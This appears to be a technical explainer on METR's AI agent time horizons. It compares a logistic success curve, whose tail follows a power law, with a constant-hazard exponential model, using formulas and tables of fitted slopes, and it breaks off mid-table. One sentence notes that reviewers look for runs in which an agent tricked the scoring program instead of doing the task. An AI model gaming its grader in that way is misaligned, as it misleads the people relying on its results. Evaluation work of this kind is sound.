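# Power-law tails in AI agent success curves: what a logistic fit in log task length predicts for week- and month-long tasks

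## Task length, success rates and the 50% time horizon

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through many steps without human help. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, on which it succeeds half the time. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) and has since published horizons for many newer models. METR wanted a scale that could cover both weak and strong models, because ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and their scores cannot be compared with one another. On this scale, GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 (2025) has one of about 110 minutes.

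A horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length. People who use the measure often want to know about the rest of the curve, especially its tail, which covers the longest tasks. An example is how often an agent with a twelve-hour horizon would succeed on a task that takes a person a week or a month.

### Human time as the yardstick

Task length here means the time a skilled human needs to complete the task, not the agent's working time. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent works alone for two hours.

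METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Two successes of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because people take half the typical time on a task about as often as they take twice as long, and because it predicted the agents' success better.

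Task length estimates exclude failed human attempts. Many of the people who failed lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, and the pay scheme rewarded quitting early on tasks that looked hopeless. Kwa and colleagues accept that excluding failures makes the estimates too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. However, METR pointed out in March 2026 that random error tends to make the longest estimates too long, because the tasks rated longest are disproportionately those whose length was overestimated by chance.

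When a task has no usable human completion time, METR relies on an expert's estimate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this applies to 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 (Time Horizon 1.1), METR's task suite of January 2026.

METR measures task length by the time hired professionals take, and they start each task without prior context. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. So a two-hour task takes roughly two hours for a new hire or freelancer, and a month-long task may take someone who knows the project much less than a month.

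Several short tasks do not add up to one long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. An example of a long task in this sense is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier repairs.

### From runs to a success curve

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. METR gives the agent instructions and a computer environment, and the agent works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it processes. A program then scores the result as a pass or a fail. Some tasks, such as speeding up a piece of code, can be done to different degrees, so METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything below it as a failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent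 tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so METR repeats each task, about 8 times in the 2025 study and 6 times in the procedure described on its measurements page. The share of runs that pass is the agent's measured success rate on that task. With eight runs, the lowest measurable rate above zero is 12.5%, so an agent with a true success rate of 1% will usually fail all eight and get the same result as an agent that can never pass.

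Nguyen and Fithian formally define the success curve, S(t), as the probability that the agent passes a randomly drawn task with human time t in a single run, so the curve averages over tasks of the same length. They assume that S(t) keeps falling as t grows, so each success rate corresponds to exactly one length. The 50% time horizon, h, is the length at which S(t) is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

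Success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at two hours is therefore an average over many two-hour tasks, and it can be far from the success rate on any one of them.

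To illustrate how these quantities are related, suppose an agent attempts thirty tasks, ten at each of three lengths, with eight runs per task.

| Task length | Runs | Passes | Success rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80 | 72 | 90% | 9 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 48 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 8 hours | 80 | 16 | 20% | 0.25 |

The last column gives the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds equal 1, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they equal 4. Odds make differences between success rates near 0% or 100% easier to see. For example, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails ten times as often as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, and their odds are 99 and 999.

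Charts of success curves plot task length on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The steps from 5 minutes to 1 hour (a factor of 12) and from 1 hour to 8 hours (a factor of 8) therefore look similar, though the first spans 55 minutes and the second seven hours. METR's tasks range from about a second to more than a day of work, so on a linear axis nearly all of them would be crowded together at the left edge.

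None of the three rows shows a 50% success rate, so finding the horizon requires a rule for interpolating between them. A straight line between the 60% and 20% points, with task length on a logarithmic axis, crosses 50% at about 1.7 hours. A line through the odds instead, also on a logarithmic scale, crosses at about 1.6 hours. The choice of rule makes little difference between measured points, but it matters for a 40-hour task. The line through the percentages reaches zero at about 23 hours, which implies that a 40-hour task is impossible, while the line through the odds still gives about a 6% chance of success. METR fits a logistic curve to all the tasks at once.

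In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machine parts last, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next stretch of work, given no failure so far. Suppose the table recorded how far 100 attempts at a long task got: 90 survive the first five minutes, 60 survive the first hour and 20 survive all eight. Between five minutes and one hour, a third of the remaining attempts fail, a rate of about 36% an hour. Over the next seven hours, two thirds of the remaining attempts fail, but the rate is only about 15% an hour. The invented agent therefore has a falling hazard. An agent with a constant hazard would run the same risk in every hour.

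The hazard is an interpretation of the success rates, not a direct measurement. The three rows in the table come from different tasks, and METR's scoring programs generally check the finished result without recording when a run went wrong. A falling hazard could equally mean that the eight-hour tasks are easier per hour than the one-hour tasks.

### Where METR's suites end

Until November 2026, the horizons on METR's measurements page came from two task suites, and METR keeps most of the tasks in them private. TH1.0, the suite used in the 2025 study, has 170 tasks from three sources. Of these, 66 are single-step software actions that take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take people 1 minute to 30 hours. The other 7 are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, which METR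 rates at eight hours each. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes people 3 seconds, writing a data-conversion script takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial backtesting program with custom graphics-card code takes eight hours.

In January, METR (2026) released TH1.1, which has 228 tasks after 73 were added from HCAST and 15 removed. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 of these have measured human times, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. In the earlier data, the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the leading 2025 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes in the previous version to 214 in TH1.1. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random noise, and to a lesser extent to new evaluation software.

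Data quickly become sparse above eight hours. TH1.1 has few tasks of 16 hours or more and, as METR noted in March 2026, none over 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, was already close enough to the suite's upper limit that modelling assumptions affected its result more than they affected the results of weaker models. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

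The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake, which may matter a good deal for work that lasts weeks. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

Kwa and colleagues define a month of work as approximately 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, because people cannot work around the clock. A working week is 40 hours, a third longer than the suite's 30-hour ceiling, and the month is more than five times as long as that ceiling. Timing people on month-long tasks would be expensive. Four timed attempts at one such task would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of the 2,529 hours of human work behind the 2025 study, and some of the attempts would probably fail.

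The 2025 study estimated when a future model would reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extending that trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029. The doubling time does not help predict how often a present model succeeds on a month-long task, because that requires holding the model fixed and lengthening the task.

METR has since published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that should take humans far longer than those in the original suite. The 30-hour ceiling is therefore specific to TH1.1, and any success rate derived from TH1.1 for a week or a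 month of work is an extrapolation.

The dispute is over which curve to use to extrapolate beyond the measured tasks. METR's logistic curve implies a power-law tail, in which, for long tasks, each doubling of length divides the success probability by approximately the same factor. A constant hazard rate implies an exponential curve, in which each doubling squares the success probability. The two curves can give similar success rates for tasks in the suite but differ by a factor of a thousand for a month-long task.

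## March 2025: the logistic fit and the power law inside it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's study, fitted each agent's success curve by logistic regression, the standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to a number. The number here is the logarithm of task length. The regression estimates two quantities for each agent, the horizon h and a slope β, and gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

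S(t) = σ(β (log h − log t))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task gets a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that a large family of similar tasks does not dominate the result.

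### Why a logistic curve

The form comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is a logistic function of the question's slope times the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Test designers estimate ability and difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and neither has a natural unit. Kwa and colleagues already had a measure of difficulty in human time, so they set each task's difficulty to the logarithm of its length. An agent's ability then becomes log h, which converts directly into minutes. They also gave each agent, rather than each task, its own slope, because they had far fewer agents than tasks and wanted fewer parameters.

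With this setup, each agent's horizon depends only on its own runs. In ordinary item response theory, a task's estimated difficulty depends on everyone who attempted it, so adding a new model could change the old models' scores. Kwa and colleagues also left out the guessing parameter that some test designers add. A few of the shortest tasks are multiple-choice, with a 25% chance of guessing right, but guessing matters only for the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

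The case for using the logarithm of time was empirical. A task's success rate, averaged over models, had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of its human time, higher than the average correlation of 0.73 between the results of two different models. Kwa and colleagues call this a good fit to an "exponential model", which can mislead because the line they fitted is straight in the logarithm of time and is unrelated to the exponential curve that a constant hazard produces.

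They checked the logistic fit by eye, plotting each model's success rates at different task lengths against its fitted curve. They judged the fit "fairly good", apart from a jump at about one minute, where the single-step software actions end and the HCAST tasks begin. Their appendix on alternative curve fits covers how horizons grow with release date and does not compare different shapes for the success curve.

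METR explained in January 2026 why it had kept a curve with only two parameters. It wanted a method that people could easily understand, it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters, and its analysis refits the curve about 300,000 times, mostly to compute confidence intervals. In the same post, METR recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with a large enough benchmark: a spline, which is a smooth curve joined from pieces, constrained only so that success never rises with task length. Such a curve would not assume a particular tail shape. METR still uses one logistic curve per agent on its measurements page.

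### From log odds to a power law

The power law takes a few lines of algebra to find. The inverse of the logistic function is the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. Applying it to both sides of the regression equation, with natural logarithms throughout, gives

ln(S/(1 − S)) = β (ln h − ln t)

Exponentiating both sides removes the logarithms:

S/(1 − S) = (h/t)^β

So the odds of success are exactly a power of task length, at every length. Doubling a task always divides the odds by 2^β. Solving for S gives

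S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Statisticians know this as the log-logistic curve. When t is much larger than h, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and

S(t) ≈ (h/t)^β

This is a power law with exponent β. The tail of a logistic function is exponential in its argument, and the argument here is linear in the logarithm of task length, so the tail is a power of task length.

The two horizons that METR usually publishes are enough to recover β. At the 80% horizon the odds are 4, so (h50/h80)^β = 4, where h50 and h80 are the 50% and 80% horizons. Taking logarithms gives

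β = ln 4 / ln(h50/h80)

In the March 2025 version, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 80% horizon, around 15 minutes, and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio of the two horizons is 3.93, so β = 1.386/1.370, or about 1.01. Because the 15 minutes is rounded, β could be anywhere from 0.96 to 1.06. In the revised paper, the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to β between 1.0 and 0.77.

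METR reads both horizons off the same fit, so the formula only recovers the slope that the regression estimated, and these ratios are not independent evidence about the curve. As METR pointed out, an agent that improves on tasks around its 20% horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because a single slope has to describe both.

### Where the power law becomes accurate

The shortcut (h/t)^β is always too high, and the relative error equals the odds of success. At a 10% success rate the odds are 0.11 and the shortcut is 11% too high. At 1% it is 1% too high. At the horizon it gives 100% where the logistic gives 50%.

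The local exponent is the percentage by which success falls when a task becomes 1% longer. A pure power law has the same local exponent everywhere. For the log-logistic curve, differentiating ln S with respect to ln t gives a local exponent of β(1 − S). It is β/5 at an agent's 80% horizon and β/2 at its 50% horizon, and it approaches β as success approaches zero. The next table applies this to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with h = 59 minutes and β = 1.01.

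| Task length | Log-logistic curve | Power-law shortcut | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 minutes | 50% | 100% | 0.51 |
| 2 hours | 33% | 49% | 0.68 |
| 4 hours | 19% | 24% | 0.81 |
| 8 hours | 10.7% | 12.0% | 0.90 |
| 16 hours | 5.6% | 5.9% | 0.96 |

Going from 2 to 4 hours multiplies the success rate by 0.59, and going from 8 to 16 hours multiplies it by 0.52. As tasks get longer, this factor approaches 2^(−β), which is 0.50 for this model. In the tail, each doubling therefore reduces the success rate by about the same proportion, whether it is from 50 to 100 hours or from 100 to 200. Under the constant-hazard curve, each doubling reduces the success rate by a larger proportion than the last.

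The data constrain this part of the curve only loosely, as the results on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems show. Kwa and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 4% of its RE-Bench runs, compared with 10.7% on the fitted curve. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 40%, compared with 17% on a curve with its horizon of a little under two hours and β of about 1.07. With only seven such tasks, these misses are weak evidence against the logistic shape, but they don't support it either.

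The task length at which the power-law region begins depends on both h and β. Success falls to 10%, and the shortcut comes within 11% of the full formula, at a length of h × 9^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that is 8.6 hours, well within the range of task lengths in the suite. For a flatter curve it is much longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public run data and obtained a horizon of 664 minutes and β of 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6. With those values, success reaches 10% only at about 415 hours. At 30 hours, the upper limit of TH1.1, the curve still gives 35% success and a local exponent of 0.39. For the strongest agents, then, the measured tasks cover the shoulder of the curve and none of the power-law region, so success rates for long tasks should be computed with the full formula instead of the shortcut.

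### The hazard

If S(t) is treated as a survival curve, its hazard is the local exponent divided by t:

hazard = β(1 − S)/t

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the hazard is 0.81 per hour at 15 minutes, 0.51 per hour at 59 minutes, 0.11 per hour at 8 hours and 0.06 per hour at 16 hours. In the tail, 1 − S is close to 1 and the hazard approaches β/t, which does not depend on the horizon. Two agents with the same β but very different horizons would therefore have nearly the same hazard at a length far beyond both horizons. The stronger agent has a higher success rate there only because fewer of its runs failed earlier.

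The limit β/t also explains why, for long tasks, each doubling of task length multiplies the success rate by the same factor. Going from t to 2t adds twice as much work as going from t/2 to t, but at half the hazard, so the accumulated risk is the same. Integrating β/t from t to 2t gives β ln 2, so the share of runs that survive the stretch is e^(−β ln 2) = 2^(−β).

The hazard near the start of a task depends on β. If β is below 1, the hazard is highest at the very beginning and falls steadily from there. If β is exactly 1, the hazard is 1/(h + t), which falls from 1/h at the start to half that at the horizon. If β is above 1, the hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak at t = h(β − 1)^(1/β), then falls. The peak comes early when β is only a little above 1. With Zhao's values for GPT-5 on TH1.0 (h = 121 minutes, β = 1.11), the peak is at about 17 minutes. Every fitted value in this section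 therefore implies a hazard that declines over the hours-long tasks, though not necessarily within any single task.

### Thin on one axis, heavy on the other

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR described the logistic curve as having "thin tails" for short tasks. This description is consistent with a power law, although it sounds like the opposite.

For tasks much shorter than the horizon, the failure rate 1 − S is close to (t/h)^β, which is also a power of t. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve gives a failure rate of about 1.6% on one-minute tasks and 0.16% on six-second tasks, so failure falls in proportion to task length. On METR's logarithmic axis, each tenfold reduction in length is a step of the same size. Each step divides the failure rate by about ten, so failure falls exponentially along that axis and the tail is thin there.

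One of the alternatives METR compares in the note is the Cauchy sigmoid, 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, which has a thicker tail, approaching its limits far more slowly than the logistic function. For a six-second task, x = β (ln h − ln t) is about 6.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that x, the logistic function gives about 1 failure in 640 runs, and the Cauchy function about 1 in 20.

In the logistic fit, the success rate at r times the horizon equals the failure rate at 1/r of the horizon, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 20% failure rate at 15 minutes implies a 20% success rate at about 3.9 hours. The long tail is also thin on the logarithmic axis, but it is a power law in time, and so heavier than an exponential. Because one slope sets both tails, unexpected failures on very easy tasks can change an agent's predicted success on very long ones. This is part of why the 2026 refits disagree.

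### Logarithms to base 2

METR's code takes the logarithm of task length to base 2, and the slope it prints is therefore not β. If the raw coefficient is c, with

logit S = a + c log2(t)

then β = −c/ln 2, and ln 2 is 0.693. Jacob Hilton (2025), in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, ran METR's code and published the raw numbers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the coefficient is −0.70 and the intercept a is 4.13. Dividing 0.70 by 0.693 gives β = 1.01, in agreement with the value from the two horizons. The intercept gives the horizon as 2^(4.13/0.70), which is about 60 minutes.

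The raw coefficient is the change in log odds per doubling of task length, so a coefficient of −0.70 multiplies the odds by e^(−0.70), or 0.50, with each doubling. It is wrong only when used as the power-law exponent. The equation in the paper uses "log" without specifying a base, so a reader would get the wrong answer by putting a coefficient from the code into METR's formula for other horizons, h80 = h50 × (1/4)^(1/β). With 0.70 in place of 1.01, the formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 8 minutes instead of 15.

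The same mistake matters more in the tail. At a hundred times the horizon, an exponent of 0.70 gives a success rate of 3.8%, while the correct exponent of 1.01 gives 0.95%. Using the coefficient from a fit on base-10 logarithms as the exponent would instead make the predicted success rate too low, since that coefficient is 2.3 times β.

### Fitted exponents

Hilton tabulated the slopes for 14 models and for the people METR had timed, using the 2025 study's tasks. The table shows eight of the fifteen rows, with the raw coefficient and the factor by which each doubling of task length eventually divides the success rate.

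| Agent | Raw coefficient | β | Tail factor per doubling, 2^β |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | −0.78 | 1.13 | 2.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.70 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.66 | 0.95 | 1.93 |
| o1-preview | −0.61 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| GPT-4o | −0.57 | 0.82 | 1.77 |
| o1 | −0.51 | 0.74 | 1.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.49 | 0.71 | 1.64 |
| Humans | −0.39 | 0.56 | 1.47 |

The slopes for all 14 models lie between 0.71 and 1.13, with a median of about 0.82, and only two are above 1. Across these models, the slope stayed within a factor of 1.6 while the horizon grew more than a thousandfold, from about 2 seconds to 59 minutes. Hilton gives a reason to expect a slope near 1. His slope estimates are probably a little low, because METR's code at the time included a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly shallower.

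The coefficients in the human row imply a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, which matches the figure Kwa and colleagues give for their human professionals. They consider that figure artificially low because of the incentives in the pay scheme. The shallow slope of 0.56 comes from the same attempts, so it describes paid contractors under those incentives and is a poor guide to how human success declines with task length.

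For newer models, Zhao refitted both METR suites without the penalty and reported 1/β for every model with a horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table below converts these values to β.

| Model | h, TH1.0 (min) | β, TH1.0 | h, TH1.1 (min) | β, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 0.92 | – | – |
| o3 | 107 | 1.07 | 188 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 121 | 1.11 | 241 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 132 | 1.00 | 294 | 0.80 |
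| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 195 | 0.88 | 336 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | – | 100 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | – | – | 100 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 218 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | – | 465 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 664 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 1,029 | 0.67 |

On TH1.1, nine of the ten models have β below 1, and Gemini 3 Pro is at 1.007. All four models that appear on both suites have a longer horizon and a smaller β on TH1.1. GPT-5's horizon doubles and its β drops from 1.11 to 0.79. The three models with the longest horizons also have the three flattest curves.

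Zhao gives no confidence intervals for β, so small differences, such as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and an exact 1, are not meaningful. His horizons also differ from METR's because he selects and weights tasks somewhat differently. For Claude Opus 4.6, his fit gives a 50% horizon of 664 minutes, and METR's gives 719. His slope for this model still agrees with METR's numbers. The March 2026 note implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon, and the two-horizon formula then gives a β of about 0.59.

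Differences of this size in β have little effect on the success rate near the horizon but a large effect far beyond it. At twice the horizon, a β of 1.1 gives a success rate of 32% and a β of 0.6 gives 40%. At twenty times the horizon, the rates are 3.6% and 14%.

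## May 2025: the constant-hazard alternative

The logistic curve doesn't explain how an agent fails partway through a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a curve that does, and that needs no slope parameter. He began by asking why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour task, which is just one eight-hour task after another. His answer is that the agent has to get both halves right. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

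### From independent steps to a half-life

Suppose a task of length t consists of n steps, each of which takes a skilled human d minutes, so that n = t/d. The agent fails each step with probability ε, regardless of what happened before, and a single failed step ruins the task. The agent then succeeds only if it gets through all n steps:

S(t) = (1 − ε)^n = (1 − ε)^(t/d)

The horizon h is the length at which this equals one half. Solving for it gives

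h = d ln 2 / (−ln(1 − ε))

and substituting h back into the first equation gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The success curve does not depend on the step size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes corresponds equally to a 5.7% risk of failure on each five-minute step or a 1.2% risk on each one-minute step. The hazard is ln 2/h, where h is the horizon, or 0.70 per hour for this model at every task length. On the logistic fit, the hazard instead falls steeply over tasks of several hours.

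Ord assumes that only the total human time matters, so the steps need not be equal. An agent has the same chance of success on one 60-minute task, on six 10-minute tasks in a row, and on a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks. In symbols, S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b) for any two lengths a and b. Among curves that fall steadily from 100%, only the exponential has this property. For example, a log-logistic curve with β = 1 gives a 33% success rate on a task of twice the horizon, whereas the success rate on two one-horizon tasks in a row would be 25%.

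Setting a and b equal gives Ord's rule of thumb that doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks of a given length succeeds on 81% of tasks twice as long and 66% of tasks four times as long. The proportional drop is much larger when success is low. Two doublings take a 10% success rate to 1% and then 0.01%, while a log-logistic curve with β = 1 goes from 10% to 5.3% and then 2.7%.

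Ord calls h a half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. An atom that has lasted a century is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one. Similarly, in this model, an agent ten hours into a task is no more likely to go wrong than it was at the start. The half-life and the ten hours are both measured by how long the work would take a human.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same chain of independent steps to explain why horizons grow so fast. If each step has error rate ε, the longest task that can be completed with success rate q has n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) steps. When errors are rare, this is close to −ln q / ε, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate falls by a constant factor each year, the horizon grows exponentially.

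Ord also took METR's trends as evidence that the hazard was halving about every seven months. In the first version of METR's study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days, as they would if a constant hazard halved at that rate. In the version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) on Forethought's website, he also claims that dividing the hazard by k at all times multiplies every horizon by k, whatever the shape of the curve. That is true only if the hazard is constant. Halving the hazard everywhere replaces each success rate with its square root. On a log-logistic curve with β = 1, this triples the 50% horizon and multiplies the 80% horizon by 2.25. For both horizons on that curve to double, the hazard must halve on very short tasks and barely change on very long ones. So the matching trends at 50% and 80% do not show that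 the hazard has fallen on long tasks.

### One parameter instead of two

Ord's evidence was a figure from METR's paper that shows the success rates of six agents in bins of task length, along with the fitted logistic curves. He added an exponential curve for each agent, which also looks like an S on a logarithmic time axis. He judged that the exponential fitted about as well as the logistic overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one free parameter instead of two and is the simplest curve in survival analysis. It also has a plausible mechanism, since long tasks contain many subtasks and current agents are poor at recovering when one goes wrong.

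The logistic and constant-hazard curves can easily appear to fit equally well over the range of task lengths that METR measured. The table compares the two curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with both set to 50% success at 59 minutes.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 66% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 24% | 33% |
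| 4 hours | 6% | 19% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 10.7% |

The curves differ by at most about 4 percentage points below the horizon and about 14 above it. The gap is widest at four or five hours, where METR's original suite has few tasks. In the last row, one curve is about thirty times higher than the other, but the difference also looks small on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%.

The seven eight-hour RE-Bench problems allow a rough check of that last row. The table uses the horizons and slopes from METR's original suite.

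| Agent | Horizon | Constant hazard at 8 hours | Log-logistic at 8 hours | Measured on RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39 min | 0.02% | 14% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 0.4% | 11% | 4% |
| o3 | 110 min | 5% | 17% | 40% |

All three agents did much better than a constant hazard predicts. The log-logistic curve is also wrong, but it is too high for some agents and too low for others. Fitting the half-life to all the tasks, instead of taking it from the logistic horizon, would probably not close the gap. For o1 to reach 7% at eight hours, its half-life would have to be about two hours, and it would then succeed on about 80% of the 39-minute tasks, where the logistic fit gives 50%. The check is still weak, because a few problems that happen to suit AI agents would raise all three results.

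Ord called his results "merely suggestive" and left a formal statistical comparison of the two curves, along with tests on other task suites, to others. The comparison matters because having fewer parameters is only a small advantage with this much data. Under the Akaike information criterion, a standard way of trading fit against complexity, an extra parameter is justified if it makes the observed results more than about 2.7 times as probable. With some 170 tasks and eight runs of each, even a small but consistent improvement in fit would be enough to justify one.

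He claimed only that agents seemed to fail at a roughly constant rate, and that the data did not justify assuming a systematic rise or fall in the hazard. He suggested using a constant hazard as a baseline, so that any departure from it would be a clue to what agents do wrong or right.

The mechanism is also open to question, because Ord's chain treats every mistake as final. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, which is close to what Ord describes. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1 were of this kind. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, for example by submitting an answer without checking it. Kwa and colleagues concluded that newer models adapt to their mistakes much better. An agent that can repair some of its errors might still have a constant, lower hazard,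 but independent steps no longer guarantee one.

### The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon

With only one parameter, the exponential curve fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon for every agent. This is roughly a third because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8³ = 0.512 chance of completing all three. By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

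METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a ratio of 0.25 between the 80% and 50% horizons. Ord considered this close to the 0.322 that a constant hazard predicts and within the margin of error, which is reasonable for one model. But the other models' ratios are also below 0.322. METR's revised paper reports a four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons, while a constant hazard requires a gap of 3.1 times. On a log-logistic curve, a ratio of 0.322 corresponds to β = 1.22, and none of the 14 slopes that Hilton published is that high.

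These ratios come from logistic fits, so they might partly reflect the logistic shape. Checking the odds avoids this problem. Under a constant hazard, the odds of success are 1/(2^(t/h) − 1), and doubling the task length divides them by 2^(t/h) + 1, which is always more than 2 and is exactly 3 at the horizon. A logistic fit to data from a true constant-hazard agent would therefore have a slope above 1, apart from sampling error. Only two of Hilton's 14 models have a slope above 1. The penalty in METR's code and careless failures on very easy tasks could account for a few values just under 1, but a median of 0.82 is harder to explain that way.

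### How quickly human success declines

Ord himself noted that the results of the people METR hired were some evidence against his constant-hazard model. Kwa and colleagues plotted these people's success rates against task length, as they had for the agents. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and in 236 of 249 on the single-step software actions. Because METR offered pay for up to eight hours on each task, Kwa and colleagues had expected a horizon of around eight hours, but they found one of an hour and a half.

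Ord noticed that this human curve falls more slowly than an exponential. Starting from 50% at 1.5 hours, he wrote that a constant hazard would give 25% at 3 hours, 12.5% at 6 hours and 6.25% at 12 hours, whereas people still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. His figures are wrong after 3 hours because he halved the success rate with each doubling of length, which gives a power law with an exponent of 1, instead of squaring it. A constant hazard gives 6.25% at 6 hours (four half-lives) and 0.39% at 12 hours (eight half-lives). The human success rate at 12 hours was therefore at least fifty times what a constant hazard predicts, not the three times that follows from his figures.

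Ord offered two explanations. People may be better than agents at going back to fix a failed subtask, in which case their hazard really does fall. He thought this would point to a notable inefficiency in current AI. Or the curve may pool people of different ability. Even if each person has a constant hazard, the group's success rate then falls more slowly than any exponential, because the weaker people fail early, leaving mostly stronger ones.

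Mixing people with different half-lives can have a large effect. For example, suppose half of the people have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 9 hours.

| Task length | One half-life of 1.5 hours | Ord's figures | Two equal groups, 0.5 and 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 51% |
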